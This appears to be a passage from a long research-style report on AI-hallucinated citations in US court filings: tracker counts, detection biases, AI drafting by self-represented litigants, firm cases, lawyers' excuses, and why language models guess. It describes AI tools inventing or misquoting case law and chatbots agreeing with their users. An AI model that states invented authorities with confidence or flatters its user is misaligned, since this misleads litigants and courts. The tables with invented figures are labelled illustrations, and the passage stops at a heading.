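In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a case in the federal trial court in Oregon, the plaintiffs' side deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law they had been cited to support. According to Vaquill, the court held in December 2025 that this was not a correction and called it a coverup.

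It is not clear that such errors are replacing invented cases. In *A Ceaseless Struggle*, Calvert (2026) quotes the Fifth Circuit's remark that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes" or false statements of law. But the court wrote this in February, when the number of recorded cases was at its highest. The remark shows that subtler errors were common alongside invented cases, but it doesn't show what happened when the number began to fall.

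Each entry in Charlotin's list records the kind of error, so the list could be used to test whether subtler errors are replacing invented cases. Fifty entries dated from October 22 to November 3, 2025, give a small baseline from before the decline. Charlotin recorded at least one invented case in 45 of them. Misquotations or misrepresented sources appeared in 27, and 22 of those also had an invented case. If subtler errors are replacing invented cases, the share of entries without an invented case should now be well above the baseline of five in 50.

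The baseline also suggests why the test could miss the change. Judges and opponents may often discover misquotations only because a nonexistent case has made them suspicious of the whole document. If AI tools stop inventing cases but still misdescribe real ones, fewer readers will have that warning, and the number of recorded cases could fall faster than the number of errors.

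## How common are hallucinations among all court filings?

Nobody knows what share of US court filings contain AI hallucinations. The closest published figure comes from *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026) by Clio, a company that sells software to law firms. It is about one recorded hallucination case for every 41,000 court cases. The true share must be higher, because many errors are never recorded.

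### From filing to recorded case

The number of recorded cases is roughly the product of six numbers:

*filings × share drafted with AI × share of those filed with a false citation × chance that someone notices × chance that a court writes about it × chance that a tracker finds the decision*

The number of recorded cases changes in proportion to each of these factors. For example, if opponents and judges become twice as likely to notice false citations, the number doubles even if nobody files more of them.

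State courts received 12.5 million civil cases in 2023, up from 11.3 million in 2022, according to Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts*. Diane Robinson of the National Center for State Courts, which collected the data, said court administrators don't know for certain whether generative AI caused any of the increase. If it did, AI is raising both the number of filings and the share drafted with it.

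Whether a false citation ends up in a filing depends on the person checking as well as on the language model. Clio describes a brief with 19 citations, of which only the fourteenth is false. A lawyer who checks the first ten and finds them all correct may trust the rest. If the false citation were equally likely to be in any of the 19 positions, checking ten would miss it almost half the time.

Opponents and judges can miss even obvious errors. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, the California case in which 21 of a brief's 23 quotations were made up, the opposing lawyers learned of the problem only after the court demanded an explanation, according to UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify*. In *Elizondo v. City of Laredo*, another court urged lawyers to flag more citation errors because they might otherwise "persist undetected".

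In many lawsuits, the defendant never responds, and the court can then grant the other side a default judgment. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 debt collection cases in which a Los Angeles court had granted one. They found that 4% had major defects that should have prevented the judgment, and 10% had inconsistencies that called for a smaller award. The audit suggests how much an overworked court can miss when nobody objects, though it wasn't about AI errors.

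Even when someone notices a hallucinated citation, it may not lead to a court decision. Clio describes a lawyer who found hallucinated citations in an opponent's brief and told him rather than the judge. He threatened her with sanctions, then about a week later refiled the brief with the citations corrected, without acknowledgement. Clio recommends giving opponents the chance to correct such errors as a courtesy.

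Trackers also miss many of the decisions that courts do write, especially in state courts. *Pro Se Automation* draws on about 4.6 million federal civil cases from fiscal years 2005 to 2026, excluding those brought by prisoners. That is around 210,000 a year, while state courts receive about 60 times as many civil cases. Yet about 720 of the US cases on Charlotin's list in June 2026 were federal, and only 340 came from state courts. By this rough calculation, federal courts produced more than a hundred times as many recorded cases relative to the number of civil cases they received. Part of this gap is probably real, because many state cases are small debt claims that end without anyone writing a legal argument. But part of it must come from the difficulty of finding state decisions.

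### An example with invented numbers

All the numbers in this table are invented to show that recorded cases can multiply while AI becomes more accurate, and can fall while the problem grows.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filings that cite legal authorities | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Share drafted with AI | 2% | 20% | 30% |
| Share of AI-drafted filings with a false citation | 2% | 1% | 1% |
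| AI-drafted filings with a false citation | 4,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| Chance that someone notices | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that a court writes about it | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Chance that a tracker finds the decision | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Recorded cases | 40 | 400 | 300 |

Between the first and second years, the error rate per AI-drafted filing halves, but ten times as many filings involve AI, so the number of filings with false citations rises fivefold. People are also twice as likely to notice a false citation, so recorded cases rise tenfold. The tracker's count therefore overstates the growth of the problem and doesn't show the improvement in accuracy.

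In the third year, judges are used to false citations and write about fewer of them. Recorded cases fall by a quarter, although bad filings have risen by half. Similar changes could have caused both the real rise in 2025 and the apparent decline in 2026, so neither is enough to show whether AI-drafted filings are becoming more accurate.

The example also treats all false citations as equally noticeable. Misrepresented cases are harder to notice than invented ones, so a real calculation would need separate numbers for each.

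### Clio's one in 41,000

Docket Alarm, a database of court records, contains roughly 40 million US cases filed since January 1, 2023. Clio compared that total with 955 US cases from Charlotin's list, which equal about 0.002% of it. The 40 million cases contain about 200 million filings, so there is about one recorded hallucination case for every 200,000 filings.

Clio sells AI research tools to lawyers, so a low estimate helps its business. It calls hallucinations "extraordinarily rare", blames them largely on general-purpose chatbots, and recommends tools "grounded in real legal authority", such as its own. Clio admits that it is "obviously not unbiased" about its products. Laine and Charlotin both have something to gain if people worry about hallucinations, so an estimate from a company with partly opposite incentives is useful.

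The estimate is a minimum because it includes only errors that someone caught. Clio says the real number is "almost certainly higher" but doesn't estimate how much higher. In the invented example, only 1% or 2% of the bad filings became recorded cases. If only 1% of real bad filings were recorded, about one in every 420 court cases would contain a hallucination.

The figure of 955 was also out of date. An earlier version of the article on the legal blog network LexBlog gives the same US figure with a worldwide count of 1,400. Clio later raised the worldwide count to 1,600 but did not update the US figure. By the start of June 2026, the list had 1,058 US cases. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports a later worldwide count of 2,203, including 1,264 from 2026.

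A single average over more than three years hides the growth. If the 40 million cases were spread evenly, US courts received about 12 million a year. The table compares that number with Langham's yearly totals and the estimate of about 920 US decisions for 2026 up to October 10.

| Year | Recorded US cases | Approximate rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11 | 1 in 1,100,000 |
| 2024 | 37 | 1 in 320,000 |
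| 2025 | 524 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 2026, to October 10 | About 920 | 1 in 10,000 |

These rates are rough because many decisions concern lawsuits that began in an earlier year. But Clio's average was clearly too low for 2026, even as a measure of recorded cases.

The denominator is also too broad for judging how risky AI is. Most of the 200 million filings probably involved no AI, especially in the early years, and many are routine documents that cite no cases, such as proof that someone delivered the papers. Suppose people drafted one in ten filings with AI and one in five of those cited a case (these shares are also invented). That would leave 4 million relevant filings and raise the rate from one in 200,000 to about one in 4,200, not counting errors that nobody caught.

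### AI drafting in Bay Area lawsuits

A Stanford University study from November 2026 offers some evidence of how many lawsuits people draft with AI. The researchers examined complaints, the documents that open lawsuits, from four state courts, but the published results mostly cover two counties in the San Francisco Bay Area. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, the university's summary, reports that the share of complaints in Santa Clara County with signs of AI drafting rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. The share in San Francisco was also more than a third, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026), which notes that the figures exclude debt collection cases. Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026) gives separate figures for lawyers and self-represented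 litigants.

| Complaints | Year | Share with signs of AI drafting |
|---|---|---|
| Santa Clara, all examined | 2022 | Near zero |
| Santa Clara, self-represented | 2024 | 19% |
| Santa Clara, self-represented | 2026 | 72% |
| Santa Clara, lawyers | 2026 | About a third |
| Santa Clara, all examined | 2026 | More than a third |
| San Francisco, all examined | 2026 | More than a third |

Self-represented litigants used AI much more often, but lawyers probably filed most of the AI-drafted complaints. In Santa Clara, the overall share of complaints with signs of AI could be close to the lawyers' share only if lawyers filed most of the complaints. If the overall share was 38%, for instance, self-represented people filed about 12% of all complaints, and lawyers filed about three quarters of the complaints with signs of AI.

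Nationally, self-represented litigants account for about 60% of recorded cases. An AI-drafted document may therefore be more likely to lead to a recorded case when no lawyer is involved. The comparison is rough because it compares complaints in one county with decisions nationwide, many of which are about other kinds of filing.

### How the researchers estimated the share

AI detectors are programs that score documents based on typical features of AI-written text. To interpret the scores, the researchers needed legal documents that people had certainly written with AI. They used nearly 1,000 filings from Charlotin's list that judges had flagged for fake citations, and combined them with control documents in a test collection called PhantomDocket. Their method, ScoreMix, estimates how many new complaints resemble the flagged filings more than filings from before ChatGPT.

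To see how this kind of calibration works, suppose a detector flags 80% of known AI filings and 5% of filings from before ChatGPT, and then flags 32% of this year's complaints. If the true share of AI-drafted complaints is *x*, the detector should flag 80% of *x* and 5% of the rest. Solving for *x* gives (32 − 5) ÷ (80 − 5), or 36%. This estimate can be right even though the detector is wrong about many individual complaints.

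Stanford HAI describes the hallucinated filings as ones where "we *know* AI must have been used". This is a little too strong, since Charlotin includes some cases in which AI use remained unconfirmed. A few human mistakes among nearly 1,000 filings would not change the estimate much. A bigger problem is that the examples come from people who didn't check what the AI had written. A carefully edited AI draft will look less like these examples, so ScoreMix may miss many careful users. The researchers call their estimates conservative. The estimates could also be too high if people who write their own complaints have started to copy phrases and templates that originally came from AI.

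### What AI detectors can't tell

The same AI detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the 2026 Santa Clara complaints, depending on its settings. Legal writing is difficult for detectors because its narrow vocabulary and repeated standard wording leave fewer clues. The detectors also may not have been trained on legal documents. The researchers tried two existing detectors, Pangram and EditLens, and found that each either failed to detect AI automatically or needed extensive tuning.

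This makes it hard to compare studies. If two studies report different shares of AI-drafted filings, AI use may differ between the courts, or the results may have come from different detectors or settings.

Detectors are even less reliable for judging a single person's filing. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* cites research in which detectors disproportionately flagged writing by non-native English speakers, many of whom go to court without a lawyer. In another study, paraphrasing AI text reduced a detector's accuracy from 70.3% to 4.6%. Documents that mix human and AI writing, such as a complaint that someone drafted with a chatbot and then corrected, also cause problems.

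Estimates for a whole collection can correct for some of these mistakes. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) describes an earlier study that used this approach on peer reviews for AI conferences and estimated that language models had substantially modified 6.5% to 16.9% of the text. But the correction works only if the detector makes mistakes at the same rate in the new documents as in the examples. If more non-native speakers were filing complaints in 2026 than before ChatGPT, the detector could mistake some of that change for AI use. The Stanford researchers also expect detection to become harder as developers train models to imitate human writing.

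None of this measures errors. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford HAI who did not take part in the study, told reporters that using AI to draft a document "doesn't imply anything about quality". Dan Ho, one of the study's authors, thinks AI could improve the complaints of people who otherwise have little access to legal knowledge, but he also worries about arguments that cite real cases and still "shouldn't be relied upon". Complaints mostly describe facts and usually cite fewer cases than briefs do, so an AI-drafted complaint may contain no citations that could be false. If people draft far more filings with AI than anyone assumed, the known errors amount to a lower rate per AI-drafted filing.

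### What an audit would need

The most direct way to measure how common hallucinations are is to check a random sample of filings, but no openly published study of US courts seems to have done this. In *What A Court Doc Audit Reveals About Erroneous Filings*, an article for subscribers to the legal news service Law360, Ash (2026) asks what a careful audit of a thousand recent court documents would find.

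Other collections can't provide a general error rate because they contain only filings selected for their errors. In *Solving Hallucinations with LOIS*, the legal software company Filevine describes testing its citation checker on 68 federal filings by lawyers whom courts had already sanctioned or admonished. The software verified 61.8% of the 2,073 citations it checked. This gives some idea of how many citations fail in briefs that judges have criticised, but the sample has no ordinary briefs for comparison. Liu and colleagues' collection of more than 1,000 filings has the same limitation.

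Scientific publishing has better data than the courts on how common hallucinations are. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports an audit of 17,842 papers from three conferences on language technology. The share with hallucinated references rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025. These papers are public and easy to collect, whereas court filings are scattered across thousands of courts, and many are available only for a fee.

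A similar audit of courts would have to include state trial courts and draw a large random sample of filings that cite legal authorities. If ten of a thousand sampled filings contained hallucinations, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%. If none did, the true share could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 filings per million. Comparing lawyers with self-represented litigants, or one year with another, would require several thousand filings in each group.

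The checking would have to be very accurate, because when errors are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can produce more false alarms than real errors. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of the references in a set of AI survey papers were "phantom citations". Most of these were caused by mistakes the software made when extracting and classifying the references. A new check of the original files found a rate of about 0.14% for 50 surveys.

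Software alone could make the same mistake with legal citations. Verma asked 14 model configurations whether real citations in legal briefs supported the claims attached to them, and the most cautious one wrongly flagged 5.4% of the valid citations. Suppose an audit covered 1,000 briefs with 20 citations each, and 20 of the 20,000 citations were false. With a 5.4% error rate, the model would flag more than 1,000 correct citations along with whichever of the 20 false ones it caught. Lawyers would have to read the cited decisions to tell which were false.

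Auditors would also need to check filings from before ChatGPT in the same way, since people made citation errors before AI. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) does this for scientific papers. It treats the earlier rate of references that match no known publication as ordinary error, and attributes only the increase above that rate to language models. With this method, auditors of court filings wouldn't have to decide whether a chatbot or a typing mistake produced each false citation.

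If the sampled filings were at least a year old, auditors could follow each one with errors through the court record to see whether an opponent noticed them, whether the judge wrote about them, and whether the decision appeared on Charlotin's list. A few dozen of these filings would be enough for a rough first estimate of how many errors never become recorded cases.

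## Who files them, and how do they come to do it?

People without lawyers account for about 60% of recorded cases, by Laine's count and others, and lawyers for nearly all the rest. In federal court, self-represented plaintiffs bring less than a quarter of civil lawsuits, so people without lawyers are heavily over-represented among the recorded cases there. In state courts, 60% might be no more than expected, since about three quarters of civil cases involve at least one party without a lawyer, according to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026).

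### More lawsuits without lawyers

The share of federal lawsuits brought by people representing themselves hardly changed for a long time, then rose after ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined about 2.8 million federal civil filings from fiscal years 2008 to 2025, excluding prisoners' petitions. Self-represented plaintiffs brought 11.33% of these suits before the release and 16.94% afterwards. In the last quarter of fiscal 2025, their share was 22.3%.

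The average number of self-represented suits per quarter rose from 4,152 to 6,423, while suits by plaintiffs with lawyers fell by about 1,000. Even if all of those 1,000 plaintiffs had sued without a lawyer instead, they would explain less than half of the increase. Most of it must come from people who would not otherwise have sued in federal court.

Cohen-Sasson also used an interrupted time series, which fits a line to the earlier quarters and tests whether the later ones start higher or climb faster. The self-represented share did not clearly jump when ChatGPT came out, but its growth sped up from less than 0.1 percentage points a year to about 3, as one would expect if people took up the tool gradually. The share rose from 28% to 36% in civil rights cases but barely changed in intellectual property, where a layperson needs more than a well-written complaint.

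*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) found a similar rise. It counted the cases differently but relied largely on the same government database, so it is not independent confirmation. Self-represented cases averaged 23,210 a year from fiscal 2005 to 2022 and reached 41,490 in fiscal 2025. In all but six states, the 2025 number was higher than in any year before ChatGPT.

Neither paper proves that AI caused the rise. Georgetown Law's response to Shah and Levy suggests other causes, including growing household debt and the federal government's retreat from consumer protection and civil rights enforcement in 2025. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts points out in Law360's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* that self-represented filings also rose by nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013, around the time of the Great Recession.

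Debt doesn't explain the increase well. People who fall behind on their debts mostly end up as defendants, and Shah and Levy found that cases with only a self-represented defendant fell from an average of 4,650 a year to 3,896. Nearly all the growth came from plaintiffs. The enforcement cuts could have added to the jump in 2025, but self-represented cases had already risen by 15% the year before. The recent increase was also faster than the recession-era one, at over 50% in two years rather than spread over six. AI is probably the main cause, though nobody has shown how many of these people would have sued without it.

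### Signs of AI in their complaints

To find out how many self-represented plaintiffs were using AI, Cohen-Sasson collected 12,842 of their complaints from CourtListener, a free archive of court documents. Some plaintiffs had filled in a standard court form, while others had written the whole complaint themselves.

He scored the complaints on three features that other researchers have linked to AI text: sentences of similar length, frequent use of words that chatbots favour, and a varied vocabulary. He ranked every complaint on each feature and flagged those whose average rank was above the 75th percentile. Some complaints from before ChatGPT also scored that high, so he subtracted the share flagged in that period from the share flagged later. This left 13.9% of the complaints written without a form and 4.3% of those on forms.

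The method can detect only AI use that shows in the style. It would probably miss someone who asked a chatbot for cases and then wrote the complaint in their own words. This may partly explain why the Stanford researchers' estimate for self-represented complaints in Santa Clara was so much higher, at 72%. Another possible reason is that their figure is from 2026, while Cohen-Sasson's data end in 2025.

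One of his checks on the method is weak. The flagged share rose almost in step with the number of ChatGPT users, but it would also have tracked nearly anything else that was growing at the time. A better check is whether the three features turn up in the same documents. Before ChatGPT, 2.08% of complaints scored high on all three, about 1.3 times the share expected if the features were unrelated. Afterwards, 8.31% did, which was 2.6 times the expected share and suggests that a common cause was producing all three.

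The flagged complaints had a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.4 in the others. Cohen-Sasson did not check whether the citations were real, but a filing with more citations has more chances to include a false one.

Most of the flagged complaints came from newcomers. In 79% of them, the plaintiff's name had not appeared before in the sample, compared with 70% of the other complaints, so habitual litigants don't explain the pattern. The flagged plaintiffs didn't seem much poorer than the rest, either. About 27% had a fee waiver, compared with 24% of the others, and a gap that small could be due to chance.

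Shah and Levy ran a commercial AI detector on 1,600 federal complaints, 200 from each year. It flagged one of the 800 from before 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. The sample includes complaints by lawyers, who are over-represented in the archive it came from, so the share among people without lawyers is probably higher than 18%. Georgetown Law mistakenly describes all 1,600 as self-represented filings.

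### What happened to the cases

Recent lawsuits are hard to compare with old ones because many haven't finished, and those that have are the quick ones. Shah and Levy therefore looked only at cases from each year that ended within 180 days of filing, and the outcomes barely changed.

| Outcome of self-represented cases | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Judge dismissed the case | About 60% | 63% |
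| Settled | About 20% | About 23% |
| Self-represented party lost | 19% | 13% |
| Self-represented party won | Under 1% | Under 1% |

Cohen-Sasson's results look worse for AI. Among finished cases whose complaints didn't use a form, judges dismissed 61.1% of the flagged cases and 53.6% of the others. The flagged cases were also more likely to end before the defendant answered (47.8% versus 39.0%).

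The two papers can both be right. Only 17.5% of the finished cases in Cohen-Sasson's comparison were flagged, so a 7.5-point gap in dismissal rates would raise the rate for the whole group by 1.3 points. The gap may also be overstated. AI use was growing, so the flagged complaints are probably newer on average. The newest cases could appear among the finished ones only if they ended quickly, and cases that end quickly are often dismissed. Cohen-Sasson acknowledges that pending cases may distort his results, but unlike Shah and Levy, he did not apply a fixed time limit.

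Law360 also reports that plaintiffs won 6.4% of the AI-flagged cases and 8.4% of the others. That difference means very little, because only 47 of the flagged cases had a clear judgment for either side, so 6.4% is three wins.

Neither paper shows that false citations led to the dismissals. Cohen-Sasson attributes them to AI removing two obstacles that used to stop weak lawsuits. Writing a complaint was hard work, and a lawyer might have advised against filing it. A chatbot makes the writing easy and tends to agree with its user. Adding citations doesn't help much, because a federal complaint's survival depends mainly on whether the facts it alleges make a plausible claim.

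### Why they are easily misled

Lou and Shin, of Yale Law School, argue that people without lawyers get worse answers from AI and are less able to notice. A lawyer who asks a chatbot a question has already worked out which facts matter and what kind of claim they support. Someone without training may leave out an important fact, bury it in a long story, or start from a popular misconception about the law, which may carry over into the model's answer. When the answer cites a realistic case that supports the misconception, the person has little reason to doubt it.

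This is an inference from research on self-represented litigants and on language models, not a measurement of how many false citations each group receives, but it is consistent with the over-representation in federal court. Closer reading by judges may also contribute. Shah and Levy note that federal courts give self-represented litigants' cases extra attention, including screening complaints for frivolous claims. If judges catch a larger share of self-represented litigants' errors than of lawyers' errors, recorded cases will exaggerate how much worse self-represented litigants do.

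Some of them do well with AI. Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager at Google, told Law360 that he had asked about 80 lawyers and legal organisations to sue four universities that had rejected his son, and that none would take the case. He and his son drafted the complaints with AI in early 2025, and in August 2026 they partly defeated a motion to dismiss one of the complaints. Zhong said he also uses AI to check the other side's filings for improper citations.

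### Which lawyers file them?

*Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn's Stanford CIS analysis, covers 114 US cases involving lawyers. She identified the lawyers from court orders dated June 2023 to early October 2025, then looked up the size of their firms. Some cases involved more than one firm, so the total was 129 firms.

| Size of firm | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One lawyer | 65 | 50% |
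| 2 to 25 lawyers | 51 | 40% |
| 26 to 100 | 4 | 3% |
| 101 to 1,000 | 5 | 4% |
| More than 1,000 | 2 | 2% |
| Government offices | 2 | 2% |

Ninety percent of the firms were solo practices or small firms. They may file more of the court documents, so this doesn't show that their lawyers make more mistakes. Pfefferkorn writes that small and solo practices dominate the profession but doesn't give their share, and there doesn't seem to be a published count of court filings by firm size.

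Whether solo lawyers are overrepresented in these cases depends on the missing number, which is their share of all briefs filed by lawyers. If they write half of those briefs, their half of the cases is what one would expect. If they write a quarter, each of their briefs is about three times as likely to lead to a recorded case as another lawyer's brief. Counting lawyers wouldn't settle this, since many lawyers at large firms never go to court and a single large lawsuit can produce hundreds of filings.

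Solo lawyers may well err more often. They have no colleagues to check a draft, and Pfefferkorn mentions heavy caseloads and too little support. Differences in detection could distort the comparison in either direction. Large firms often face opponents who can afford to check every citation, but the firms may also be better at correcting a mistake before a judge writes about it.

Plaintiffs' lawyers were responsible in 64 of the 114 cases, or 56%, and defence lawyers in 35. The rest were matters such as bankruptcy and family disputes, where the labels don't fit. An ordinary lawsuit has both a plaintiff and a defendant, so if the two sides were equally prone to these errors, a split as uneven as 64 to 35 would be unlikely. But some defendants never respond, and defendants are often companies or public bodies that can afford larger legal teams. The difference could be mostly another effect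 of firm size.

A few lawyers also appear more than once. Five were implicated in several cases, including a family lawyer with four in 30 days.

Of the 34 cases that named an AI tool, 18 involved ChatGPT, but six involved Westlaw's AI tools and three involved LexisNexis's. Both companies sell the databases that lawyers use to check citations, so even lawyers who pay for legal research tools can file hallucinations.

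### Sullivan & Cromwell's forty-two corrections

In April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street firm, made the same mistake. It represented the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings, a company at the centre of an alleged fraud and human trafficking ring in Cambodia. On April 9 the firm filed an emergency motion asking a New York bankruptcy court to help protect the company's assets. Boies Schiller Flexner, another firm in the case, noticed errors in the citations, and Andrew Dietderich, a Sullivan & Cromwell partner, learned of them a week later.

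Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) admitted in an April 18 letter to the judge that the motion contained AI hallucinations, and described the precautions that should have prevented them. The firm requires its lawyers to complete two training modules before using generative AI, and tells them in the training to "trust nothing and verify everything". Under its office manual, they must also check all AI output independently. Whoever prepared the motion did not follow the policy. The firm's general citation review, which doesn't depend on anyone admitting to AI use, then missed the false citations and some errors that seem to have been human. Dietderich did not name the tool or the people involved, or explain why they had skipped the check.

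A schedule attached to the letter has 42 entries, 21 for the emergency motion and 21 for other documents in the case. The firm believes AI had nothing to do with the second group. If so, at least half the entries record ordinary human errors, which a citation review should also catch.

Wilbur (2026) writes in *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors* that the AI tools had fabricated case citations. But the firm's letter mentions fabricated citations only when it defines "hallucinations" and when it describes the firm's training. Most of the corrections to the motion concern details such as page numbers, volume numbers and quotations. The motion cited a decision called *In re Soundview Elite* with the wrong volume, page and year. It also attributed a sentence about irreparable harm to that decision, and the corrected version replaces the sentence with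 a paraphrase. A reviewer who confirmed only that the case existed would have found nothing wrong.

Even the firm can have trouble telling which errors came from AI. The schedule corrects the subtitles of two human rights reports in one of the supporting declarations. Language models also make this kind of mistake, and it is more than a matter of style, although Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All These* (2026) treats the two errors as human slips over citation style.

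Joe Patrice, who wrote the Above the Law article, thinks AI may be weakening the human check. He suggests that lawyers are likely to edit a document less strictly if they first see it as a polished draft than if they put it together themselves. He doesn't know how much of Sullivan & Cromwell's work was automated, so this is a guess about the case, but it would explain how both checks failed at a firm that could afford them.

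Despite the errors, the judge allowed the liquidators to start gathering information in the United States on April 22, according to Law360's *Prince Global Holdings Limited* (2026). Law360's *Richards Layton Apologizes For AI Errors In Chancery Case* reports that the Delaware firm Richards, Layton & Finger made a similar apology and asked the court not to impose sanctions.

### How lawyers explain their mistakes

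Courts often order a lawyer to explain a false citation, and the explanations become part of the court record. Reporters for 404 Media started from Charlotin's list and obtained these explanations in dozens of cases for *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It*, published in September 2025. The lawyers were trying to avoid punishment, so they had good reason to present themselves as unlucky rather than careless. But many of the explanations include embarrassing admissions, which are easier to believe.

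Most often, the lawyers blamed someone who worked for them. In a Florida appeal, a lawyer working for free, with little experience of appeals, hired a freelance paralegal to help draft the brief. He read the draft and filed it without looking at the cases. A Hawaii lawyer had hired another lawyer by the day, and an Arizona firm had relied on a brief writer it considered experienced. A Texas lawyer who still used a dictation phone said he hadn't known his law clerk was using AI. He read her draft but did not thoroughly examine the cases in it.

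In each of these instances, the person who signed the filing could have assumed that the writer had read the cited cases. That was fairly safe before generative AI, because it was hard to write a draft full of relevant citations without first finding the cases. A chatbot can now write one in seconds, and the draft gives little sign of how the writer produced it.

The same thing can happen between firms. Lawyers from elsewhere often need a local lawyer to file for them. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which the local lawyer said he had received the brief at the last minute. The judge found that all three lawyers had broken professional rules, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only the other two.

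Lawyers also repeatedly cited time pressure. An Indiana lawyer had three days to file a brief, so he gave it to a paralegal who had once been a lawyer, and said he had no time to review the result carefully. Lawyers in Michigan were assembling about 1,500 pages of exhibits for a midnight deadline when their internet connection failed. They said they normally verified everything, but that night they missed incorrect text that AI had inserted in the descriptions of several cases. A New York lawyer whose husband had recently died said she could not concentrate on her work as she had before. Deadlines and bereavement have always caused mistakes, but when a lawyer uses AI, skipping the final check can put invented law in front of a judge rather than just a wrong page number.

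Lack of access to paid databases was part of the problem in *Mata*, and it is presumably common among people without lawyers. It is less prominent in 404 Media's collection, where several lawyers had Westlaw or Lexis but misunderstood what they were using. A Louisiana lawyer said she had "mistakenly verified" her citations with Westlaw Precision, without realising that it included AI-assisted research. She thought she was checking them against a database, but by her account the tool could itself produce false citations. She could not show the court her search history because the colleague who had produced the citations had since been suspended from practice.

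Other lawyers did not realise they were using generative AI, or that it could invent things. The lawyer in *Noland v. Land of the Free* said he had not known that it often fabricates sources. A New York clerk said she had researched a filing with Google. Google now shows AI-written summaries above many search results, so she may have copied from one without thinking of it as AI.

Editing software can cause errors even later in the process. A lawyer in Washington, DC, said he had used Lexis's AI tool for research and ignored its warning to double-check the citations. He then ran the brief through Grammarly and ProWritingAid, at one point using ProWritingAid to change all the square brackets to parentheses. He told the court he didn't know that quotations had been added or that the brief cited a nonexistent case. It isn't clear which program caused which error. But if an editing tool can change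 the wording of a quotation, a lawyer who uses one after checking the citations has to check them all again.

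## Why do language models invent citations, and do newer ones do it less?

Language models invent citations because they learn what a citation looks like much better than which citations are real. Training and testing also reward a guess over "I don't know". On a general knowledge test, the best models of late 2026 guess far less often than those of a year earlier. The evidence about legal work is mixed. When researchers at Princeton gave the same drafting tasks to successive free versions of ChatGPT, the share of false citations fell until mid-2024 but was higher again by late 2025.

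### Plausible parts, false citation

A language model writes one small piece of text at a time, favouring pieces that would be likely to come next in the text it learned from. That text contains many case citations in a standard form. The model learns from them that a volume number comes before "F.2d", a page number comes after it, and the court and year follow in brackets. It also learns which volumes go with which years.

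Liu and colleagues, the Princeton researchers, give the example "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348, 352–53 (2d Cir. 1993)". Every part of it is plausible. Many real cases have that name, volume 995 does contain decisions from 1993, and the pincite comes a few pages after the first page, as it should. But the page belongs to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

This kind of guess nearly always fails. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has learned enough to narrow a case down to 20 volumes of 1,500 pages each. Only one of the 30,000 possible first pages is right, but any of them will look normal in a citation. Since nearly every page in a reporter belongs to some decision, the citation will often lead to a real but unrelated case, as the one for "Varghese" did in *Mata*.

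For a famous case, the most likely text is usually correct. So many documents give "501 U.S. 32" after *Chambers v. NASCO* that the model has a strong pattern to follow. The pattern is much weaker for a decision that appears in the training text only once or twice.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) analyzed such errors mathematically in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Their main example is birthdays, which a model can't work out from other facts because they follow no pattern. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. They also asked three chatbots for the title of his dissertation. Each gave a different title that was plausible for a computer scientist, along with a year, but all the titles and years were wrong.

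Their proof compares writing true statements with an easier task, which is sorting plausible statements into true and false ones. A model's own probabilities can do the sorting, by treating likely statements as true and unlikely ones as false. If this sorting often fails, the model must also write many false statements:

*error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − (number of true statements ÷ number of false ones) − calibration error*

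The sorting test uses equal numbers of true and false statements, so a model with no information about a subject gets about half of them wrong. Doubling that error rate gives one, which means that nearly everything the model writes on the subject will be false. The second term is tiny for birthdays, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and would be even smaller for citations. The last term measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the frequencies in its training text, and the first stage of training normally keeps it small.

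This implies a minimum error rate for facts without a pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after that first stage. The reasoning builds on Alan Turing's method of using the number of things seen only once to estimate how many remain unseen.

Kalai and colleagues didn't test legal citations, but a citation is nearly as arbitrary as a birthday. The facts of a case, such as a passenger's injured knee, don't determine the page on which a publisher prints the decision. If the rule extends to citations, models should make many errors when citing decisions that other documents rarely mention.

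Language models may be more likely to make things up about obscure cases than about fictitious ones. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models short questions about little-known artworks and research papers, and about others that the researchers had invented. The models declined to answer more often when the item was fictitious. The researchers suggest that an obscure item leaves some trace in the training text, so a guess has a chance of being right. A lawyer who asks for precedents on a narrow point is usually asking about obscure but real decisions.

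### Why models guess

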